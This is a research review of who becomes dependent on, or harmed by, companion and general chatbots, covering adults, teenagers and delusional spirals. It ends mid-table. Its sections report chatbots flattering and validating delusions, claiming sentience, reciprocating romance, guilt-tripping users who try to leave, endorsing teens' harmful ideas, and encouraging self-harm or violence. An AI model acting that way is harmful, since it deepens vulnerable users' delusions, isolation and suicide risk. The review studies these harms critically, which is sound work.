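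The 23% is not an estimate of how many adults become dependent, because the team sorted people only by whether each rating rose or fell, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. About a fifth of the people who talked to cold chatbots showed the same pattern, so warmth can't explain most of the cases. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily activity that most of them enjoyed.

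A more practical test gave a similar result. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a companion study who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Despite this attachment, warm chatbots had no effect on average emotional health compared with cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, margin of error ±0.05) and no clear effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others (0.04, ±0.06). With margins this narrow, a large average harm from a month of short conversations is unlikely. But both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether using one is better than using none. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional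 health than people who discussed politics (−0.06).

Kirk and colleagues' main results are averages for the whole sample, not separate effects for lonely, anxious or older people. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's behavior can create attachment, but it does little to show who is most vulnerable.

### Who fared worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, looked for adults who become dependent on chatbots. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations on personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

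Few participants became very dependent. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of those who scored highest then also scored highest at the end. The differences between participants therefore mostly arose during the first week or before the trial. Earlier use of companion apps may be one cause, since people who had used them became more dependent on ChatGPT and had more trouble controlling their use of it. Older participants were also more dependent by the end.

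People who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend or believed that it shared their emotions were more dependent too. But Fang and colleagues asked about these views only at the end, so becoming dependent may have led people to trust the chatbot rather than the reverse. The evidence is better for the chatbot's voice, because the researchers assigned a male or female one at random. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex ended up lonelier and more dependent. However, the researchers tested many characteristics without predicting the results, so this finding could be a fluke.

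Other traits predicted loneliness rather than dependence. Participants who became lonelier tended to avoid their own emotions or to have a stronger need for attachment to other people. Women socialized less than men at the end of the month, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had socialized at the start.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This result is not experimental, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but some talked for one minute and others for 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without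 a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop.

Two trials seem to give conflicting results on whether emotional conversations make people more dependent on chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by about 9 points out of 100, while Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations were associated with slightly less dependence. But Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with politics, whereas Fang and colleagues compared assigned personal topics with a free choice of topic, and people who can choose may also talk about their feelings. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for time spent, which removes any effect a topic has by making people talk longer. People with a free choice did talk longer (6.0 minutes a day compared with 5.1). Kirk and colleagues' comparison is therefore the cleaner test of whether emotional conversations build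 reliance.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Most participants in these trials had little experience of companion apps, and the researchers told them when to talk. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". Users sought emotional or social support in 80% of the shared sessions. Asking people whether they use a chatbot for companionship will therefore miss many who do.

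Heavier users reported higher well-being overall, but among people with the same level of use, those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest. When the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, the gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them most. When the researchers instead used people's descriptions of the relationship, companionship users still reported lower well-being, but heavy use and confiding made no clear difference to the gap.

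People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. Those whose social network was one standard deviation smaller were about three percentage points more likely to do so. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to turn to chatbots mainly for companionship.

Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and low well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's social network, and a further test indicated that any difference was too small to matter. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports roughly that companionship use goes with the lowest well-being among people who have few others to turn to, but the statistical tests do not support this.

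In Zhang and colleagues' model, heavier use went with a larger increase in well-being for people with small social networks than for people with large ones. One standard deviation of heavier use went with an increase of about 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for people with large networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. It is equally possible that isolated people gain more from chatbots, or that isolated people who are in good spirits use them more. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey does show that isolation makes people somewhat more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but not that they are harmed more when they do.

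### Personality and attachment

Neuroticism, which many surveys have linked to gambling problems, was also a factor in a study of companion chatbot users. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Its statistical model, which included neuroticism, social network size and problematic chatbot use, explained about half of the variation in loneliness. How much people used the chatbot did not directly predict loneliness.

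This is limited evidence about dependence because the model predicts loneliness rather than dependence. Neurotic people and people with few friends tend to be lonelier whether or not they use a chatbot. The link between loneliness and problematic use is more relevant, but loneliness could be either a cause or a result of problematic use.

Liu and colleagues also used a computer method to sort their participants into seven types. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an article on chatbots and loneliness, the types range from light, cautious users to "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely but have more problematic use. The harms don't always occur together, so screening for loneliness alone would miss these people. But the types were meant to differ on loneliness and problematic use, among other measures, so it is not surprising that they do. The sorting also doesn't show why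 a person became one type rather than another.

Attachment style is more promising, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that psychologists usually measure it on two scales, attachment anxiety and avoidance (discomfort with closeness). A chatbot that always answers and never leaves might appeal strongly to someone with high attachment anxiety. The review by Dagnino and colleagues found that anxious attachment was associated with emotional dependence, but mostly in one-off surveys. In Fang and colleagues' trial, a stronger tendency toward attachment predicted later loneliness, which is a different outcome from dependence.

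De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions can also keep people using them by appealing to their wish to give care. Some apps make the chatbot seem hurt when the user tries to leave, so leaving means abandoning someone who seems to need help as well as losing comfort. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for their chatbot will be more likely to let it replace human company, even if they don't seek much comfort from it, but leaves this for others to test.

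How people see the chatbot probably matters as well. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a study in which 110 users of companion chatbots talked to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. The research chatbot's psychological impact was most closely linked to how engaged they were, how far they saw it as having a will of its own, and how much they felt they had a relationship with it. Their view of their own companion strongly predicted their view of the research chatbot, which fits the finding that former companion users became more dependent on ChatGPT. People may learn to treat one chatbot as a friend and then treat the next one the same way, or they may have been inclined to treat chatbots as friends all along.

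### Motives predicted more than traits

The main evidence against looking for a vulnerable personality comes from Suh and colleagues, who surveyed 114 American adults a year after they had taken part in an experiment on emotional uses of AI. The researchers compared people's problematic use in August 2025 with what they had reported in the summer of 2024:

| Characteristic | Correlation with later problematic use |
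|---|---|
| Uses AI for company | 0.51 |
| Uses AI to escape stress or responsibilities | 0.43 |
| Uses AI for entertainment | 0.42 |
| Uses AI for practical purposes | 0.31 |
| Age | 0.31 |
| How often the person used AI at the start | 0.22 |
| Has a mental health condition | 0.11 |
| Impulsivity | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.03 |

People who turned to AI for company had more problems a year later (first row), but people who were simply lonely did not (last row). Many lonely people presumably never think of a chatbot as company, and some people with plenty of friends do.

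Nine personal characteristics, including everything in the table except the four motives, together explained only 14% of the variation in problematic use, and only age was reliably linked to it. The four motives overlapped so much that the researchers couldn't tell which mattered most. People with stronger practical motives also had more problems, but nearly all of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. Suh and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from drifting toward emotional use, whatever a person's original reason for using AI.

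That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The researchers asked about emotional use only once, in the same survey as problematic use, so they didn't observe anyone moving from one to the other. The two measures also overlap, because the questionnaire on problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The motives are better evidence because people reported them a year earlier. But the researchers didn't measure problematic use then, so some of the people who went to AI for company may already have had a problem.

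The weak results for traits also don't rule out that some people are more vulnerable than others. With 114 participants, the true correlation for loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.21. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use, so the study compares people with few problems to people with almost none. The people most likely to be at risk also tended to drop out. Of the 35 who didn't return, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. Those who dropped out were also younger and more impulsive. Suh and colleagues call the trait results inconclusive.

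The original experiment had assigned some participants to use AI every day for five weeks for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles. A year later, they had no more problems than the other participants. Emotional conversations that someone else assigns may be less risky than those a person seeks out, though a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

### Why might older adults be more at risk?

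In both studies that followed people over time and tested age as a predictor, older people had more problems. This seems to conflict with surveys in which young people use AI for company more than older people do. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, the odds of having used AI for company fell by about 2% with each year of age, making them roughly half as high at 60 as at 30. Compulsive use was also more common among the young in the studies Dagnino and colleagues reviewed.

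These findings can all be true. Young adults may have problems more often because more of them use chatbots for company, while an older person who does the same may be more likely to become dependent. Only that higher risk per user is vulnerability in the strict sense. Similarly, few older people had a gambling problem, but some developed one late in life after losing company or routine. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially responsive to a chatbot that seems to need care.

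This is only a guess for now. Suh and colleagues' sample included just three people under 26 and four over 65, so they were mostly comparing people in their fifties with people in their thirties. Their results tell us almost nothing about the youngest adults, let alone minors. Neither study has shown that older people were lonelier or had suffered more losses.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

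Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both may be true. The longest study of this question, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed up the Character.AI users. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

People's chatbot use tended to become more personal over the year. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start later sought companionship from them more and confided in them more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had already done so. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is better evidence of a shift toward companionship than Suh and colleagues had, because the researchers asked for these descriptions twice.

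The results on harm are less clear. If chatbots reduce well-being, people who used them more at the start should have lower well-being a year later than people who started out equally happy but used them less. Zhang and colleagues found no clear direct link. They did find a very small indirect one, because early users tended to keep using chatbots, and people who used them more at the end of the year had lower well-being at that time. Through this route, one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

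They also found that people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They conclude that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use. The same pattern would appear if people who had lost a job or a partner during the year saw fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot. The analysis also didn't test whether people who were unhappy at the start went on to use chatbots more, so it can't rule out that unhappiness led to chatbot use.

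Dropout may also have biased the results. Nearly two-thirds of participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured.

Suh and colleagues' study found that loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness at the end was correlated with it (0.29). This would be expected if problematic use made people lonelier, or if something else that year caused both. The results are weak evidence against the idea that lonely people were the ones who developed problems, though the sample is too small to rule that out.

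The studies give some evidence, though not strong evidence, that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that chatbot use leads to loneliness. People with few ties are a little more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Making a chatbot friendlier doesn't make the average adult lonelier within a month, at least at ten minutes a day. It is still unknown whether using one for an hour or more a day for a year would. It is plausible that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other in some people. To detect this, researchers would need to measure loneliness, time with other people and chatbot use several times in the same people, as the better studies of social media have done.

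### Relief for lonely people

Chatbots can also help lonely people, at least for a while. De Freitas reviews experiments, some of them De Freitas's own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube videos. The companion seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. When people used it every day for a week, they felt less lonely after each session, but the benefit didn't build up from day to day.

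Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with mood. People felt better after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their emotional health. Brief relief gives people a reason to return without solving the problem that brought them. People can therefore feel better and still be dependent, which may be true of Liu and colleagues' "satisfied dependents".

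Some programs may have more lasting benefits. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who used a companion designed for wellness had better well-being and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. Suh and colleagues cite research on structured mental health programs in which a chatbot reduced anxiety most in people who were lonelier or had less support. If that holds up, lonely people may benefit more than others from a chatbot built to treat a problem, even if they also face more risk from one built to keep them talking.

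Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what it replaces. In another experiment that De Freitas reviews, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot. The comparison somewhat favored the human partners, because participants had briefly met them in person first. Still, spending an evening with a chatbot may be better than watching YouTube alone but worse than seeing a new acquaintance.

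Studies of dependence also need a suitable comparison. In a 21-day trial of 183 people, reviewed by De Freitas, word games formed more of a habit than a companion chatbot did. People can get used to almost any pleasant daily activity, so a habit of talking to a chatbot isn't enough to show that they depend on its companionship. Habit also differs from emotional dependence. Few people would grieve for a word game, but Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about. To find out which adults are vulnerable to companionship itself, researchers would have to give some of them an equally regular activity without a companion, then compare how distressed the two groups are when their activities end.

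## Are children and teenagers more vulnerable to chatbots?

Children and teenagers are probably more vulnerable than adults, but most of the evidence is indirect. The two studies that followed people over time and tested age included only adults, and they found more problems in older users. To show that minors are more vulnerable in the strict sense, researchers would have to give minors and adults the same chatbot for the same amount of time and compare the harm. Without such a study, the case rests on research into child development, records of what young people do with chatbots, tests with fictional teenage users, and a few deaths that led to lawsuits.

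### Reasons to expect it

Children readily believe that machines have feelings. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn at a game and put it in a closet while it protested. In interviews afterwards, most of the children thought the robot had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds were less likely to believe this, but more than half still saw the robot as a social being with a mind. A chatbot on a phone has no face or body, so the result may not fully apply to it.

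Surveys suggest that some children think of chatbots in a similar way. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 25% said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Only 35% of all the children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. But the survey didn't include adults, who might have done no better.

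Another reason for concern is that the appetite for excitement peaks before self-control has matured. *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking and immature self-regulation* (Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues, 2018) reports that among 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, sensation seeking peaked at 19, while self-regulation kept improving until the mid-twenties. Approval from others is also rewarding at this age. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (Sherman, Payton and colleagues, 2016), 32 teenagers had their brains scanned while they looked at photos with many or few "likes", and regions involved in reward responded more to the photos with many.

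Neither study involved chatbots. The likes supposedly came from other teenagers, and praise from a machine may matter less. The scanning study also had no adults to compare the teenagers with. The findings are consistent with teenagers finding it hard to stop using a flattering chatbot, but they don't show that teenagers find it harder than adults do.

Teenagers also have little experience of close relationships. Someone who has never had a partner may not notice how odd it is for one to be always available and never annoyed. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports a warning from Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors that relying on AI could deprive young people of practice at relationships with real people. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction. Some children use chatbots for practice. In Common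 Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of the AI users had rehearsed conversations or social skills with AI. It is not known whether that makes them better or worse at dealing with people.

*"I am here for you"* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) comes closest to comparing ages directly. In this experiment, 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two versions of a chatbot's replies to an everyday social problem. One was affectionate and promised to be there for the child, while the other stuck to information and made clear that it wasn't human. Children more often preferred the affectionate version, and parents were more likely than children to prefer the informational one. Children also found the affectionate chatbot more trustworthy, although they rated the two about equally helpful. However, parents may have been thinking of what was good for their child, and reading a short transcript is very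 different from using a chatbot for months.

### How many young people use chatbots for company?

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly for practical things. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from autumn 2025. In the survey, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. They had used them to find information (57%), for schoolwork (54%) and for fun (47%). Only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

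Figures from other surveys range from 3% to 72%, depending largely on the question. The highest comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to a presentation by Michael Robb, the organization's head of research, its broad definition of a companion covered chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters, but not homework help. A teenager who had tried out a cartoon character once would count. In the 2026 survey, 37% of the children who used AI, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

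Questions about mental health give lower figures. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an American study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support. The countries may differ, but a teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day may also not think of it as mental health support.

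Most young people who have an AI companion also seem to have a strong friendship in person. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world and found that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). If both figures are right, at least 26% had both, which is most of the 33% with an AI companion.

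### What the phone records add

People are bad at estimating how much they use their phones, so logs are a useful check. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analyzed records from 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 50% of those aged 15 to 17 used an AI app, as did 42% of those aged 13 to 14 and 20% of those aged 10 to 12. The median user spent only 0.18 minutes a day on AI apps, or about 11 seconds, and the mean was 2.37 minutes. For every 100 minutes on social apps, young people spent about 1.5 minutes on AI apps.

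These figures understate use because, for most apps, the researchers counted only time spent typing. Use has probably also grown since. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that most teenagers are replacing their friends with chatbots.

But the mean was 13 times the median, which implies that a few users accounted for most of the time. Three-quarters of users averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less, and the published quartiles imply that the other quarter accounted for at least about 89% of the total. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. As with gambling, we can learn little from an average about the people most likely to be in trouble.

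In a second study of families using the same app, Maheux, in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, examined what 3,363 young people typed. A language model, with human checks, sorted their messages into themes. Each entry in the sample was one person's messages to one app on one day, and an entry could have several themes:

| Theme | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
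| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| General role-play | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% |

Tool use was more common among older teenagers, while violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users. Users typed the most on days that involved violence, followed by sexual role-play. The 15% figure for sexual role-play is a share of days of use rather than of young people, so someone who used an app on 200 days counts 200 times, while the median user was active on only four days. Some children may also have shared a device with an older sibling or parent. Still, surveys limited to "companionship" or "emotional support" will miss much of what heavy users do.

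CBS News reports that Eva Telzer, who worked on both studies, found in focus groups that SpicyChat AI, a role-playing app intended for adults, was among teenagers' most-used apps. But in the logs, only 17 of 2,072 AI users had opened it. Teenagers may avoid such apps on phones they know their parents monitor, or the focus groups may have been unusual.

Role-play is not necessarily harmful. In *How do teens really use AI companions?*, Blake, Velloso and Carter analyzed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official online community. Many of these teenagers were writing long stories, extending the worlds of their favorite books or trying out identities, and 59% had made their own characters. Some used "comfort bots" to calm down before a test. Blake and colleagues object to treating all these uses as one risky activity called companionship. Their objection is fair, though enthusiasts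 who post in an official forum are probably not the users doing worst. People can also become attached to a chatbot they started using for other reasons, as many of the adult Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey seem to have done.

### Does the chatbot make troubled teenagers worse?

Young people who confide in chatbots tend to be unhappier than those who don't. In a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, one in five had used AI for emotional support or personal advice, and the University of Ottawa reports that these students were more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Both results could arise because unhappy children turn to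 AI for help.

In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems at the start became more dependent on AI, but those who were more dependent at the start did not develop more mental health problems. Wanting to escape and wanting company both helped to explain the link. This is somewhat reassuring about the average teenager, but the study measured dependence on AI in general and was done before companion apps became as popular as they are now. It also can't rule out serious harm to a small number of people.

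### Tests by researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can pose as minors to learn how chatbots treat them without exposing real minors to harm. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to each of ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. The chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, and none opposed all six ideas.

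How well a chatbot responds to teenagers' health emergencies seems to depend a great deal on its type. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, presented 25 chatbots with simulated emergencies such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, and companion chatbots about 22%.

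These are good tests of whether a chatbot will go along with a dangerous idea, but they can't show how often real teenagers propose one or what they do after hearing the answer. They also don't show that minors get worse replies than adults, because the researchers didn't repeat the conversations while posing as adults. Blake and colleagues add that fake accounts reflect the tester's assumptions about how teenagers use the product. The results also go out of date quickly, since companies change their models every few months.

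Reports from real users suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had been shown or told something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that he had withdrawn from ordinary life, that the chatbot had drawn him into romantic and sexual conversations, and that he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. She accused Character.AI of knowingly designing a product that was dangerous for children. The New York Times reported that a therapist had diagnosed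 him with anxiety and a mood disorder in the months before he died.

Character.AI expressed condolences and added safety features, but argued in court that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. The company barred minors from open-ended chat that November. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

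Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it that he wanted to die. They allege that it sometimes urged him to seek help but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him dangerous information. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

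After the suit, OpenAI said it would add parental controls to ChatGPT, Quartz reports. In a November 2025 court filing, the company denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. At the end of 2025, the case was still in dispute and no jury had heard it.

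If the transcripts are as the families describe, they show that a chatbot can keep talking to a child in crisis for months and respond dangerously, but they can't show how common this is. Suppose ten million teenagers use chatbots and five in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. About 500 users would then die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If 12% of those 500 had sought emotional support from a chatbot, 60 families would find such conversations afterwards. The number could be higher, because distressed teenagers are more likely to seek support.

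Lawsuits also leave out anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to get help. To estimate chatbots' effect on suicide, researchers would need to compare teenagers who used them with similar teenagers who did not. Both groups would have to be very large because suicide is rare. Detailed chat logs can still be strong evidence of what went wrong in one case, and a company doesn't need to know how common a dangerous reply is before fixing it.

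### Which minors?

A 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT for algebra is probably at less risk than an isolated 17-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night. Young people may be more sensitive to chatbots at certain ages, as they seem to be to social media, but nobody has established this. The risks also differ by age. According to AJMC (2026), older teenagers are more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice, as are girls and young women. Sexual and violent role-play is relatively more common among younger users.

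Lacking someone to turn to may be a better marker of vulnerability than age. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Those whose caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. Of those who had used it for this purpose, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 48% of AI users who found it harder to make friends had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who didn't find it hard at all.

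These figures mostly show who seeks support from a chatbot, not who is harmed by it. Kim, Xie and Yang come closer to measuring susceptibility, because every child in their experiment read replies from the same two chatbots. Those who preferred the affectionate one had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. Children with less support elsewhere therefore seem more drawn to a chatbot that promises to be there for them.

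The English survey is more encouraging, because nearly all the students who used chatbots for mental health support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals. But about two-thirds of them wanted more support. Adults may also find it hard to spot the young people who rely on a chatbot alone. In the American study that HealthDay describes, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

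## Who is at risk of delusion or suicidal crisis with a chatbot?

Adults also confide in chatbots without telling anyone else, and a few have become delusional or suicidal after days or weeks of intense conversation. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, along with hallucinations and disorganized thinking. Journalists call the cases linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. In hospital records, most of the patients had a psychiatric history, but many had never been psychotic before. It is unclear how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

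### How the loop works

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' sycophancy and tendency to make things up. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his coworkers are sending him coded messages. A friend would probably look puzzled or ask how he knows. A sycophantic chatbot treats the idea as reasonable and may invent details that support it. He takes the reply as confirmation, notices more coincidences and tells the chatbot about them. Because the chatbot writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, its earlier agreement probably makes further agreement more likely.

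The loop can continue only if nobody else steps in. Talking late into the night reduces sleep and time with other people, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists both losses among the ways chatbots might raise the risk of psychosis. Friends who would have questioned the belief no longer hear about it. The company may not notice in time either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a very small team at OpenAI can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians see some users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

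A chatbot can deepen despair in the same way. Someone might tell it that life is unbearable and will never improve. A good listener would acknowledge the pain but question the prediction. A chatbot that accepts both may leave the person feeling understood but more hopeless. If it also claims to understand them better than anyone else does, they have less reason to tell a friend or a doctor.

Researchers have tested parts of this account with simulated users. In one experiment described in the scoping review, these users voiced increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced these thoughts to varying degrees, and more when a user hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it outright.

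### Chat logs from people who became deluded

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real conversations. The researchers collected chat logs from 19 people who had been harmed, many of them members of a support group, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their own messages, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient.

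Each side seemed to encourage the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. The romance may have kept people talking, or people may have been more likely to become romantic when they already intended to talk for a long time.

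Suicidal users got inconsistent replies. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of them, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence toward others, discouraging violence after 17% of them. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

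These logs are good evidence that the loop occurs in real conversations, but they provide little information about who enters it. Only four participants gave their age or sex. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they can't tell whether chatbots flatter other heavy users just as much without making them ill. The labels also agreed with human readers on only 78% of a sample of messages.

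Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but the problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that they still behaved in ways typical of these spirals. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations* describes another 2026 test, in which every version of ChatGPT gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages too often for clinical use.

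### What psychiatric records say about the patients

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and sorted them into three groups:

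| Characteristic | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28 patients) | Ordinary chatbot use (17) | Delusions about AI, no chatbot use recorded (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalization | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| History of outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| History of suicide attempts | 18% | 41% | 32% |
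| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Schizophrenia | 25% | 47% | 18% |
| Substance-induced psychosis | 4% | 6% | 0% |

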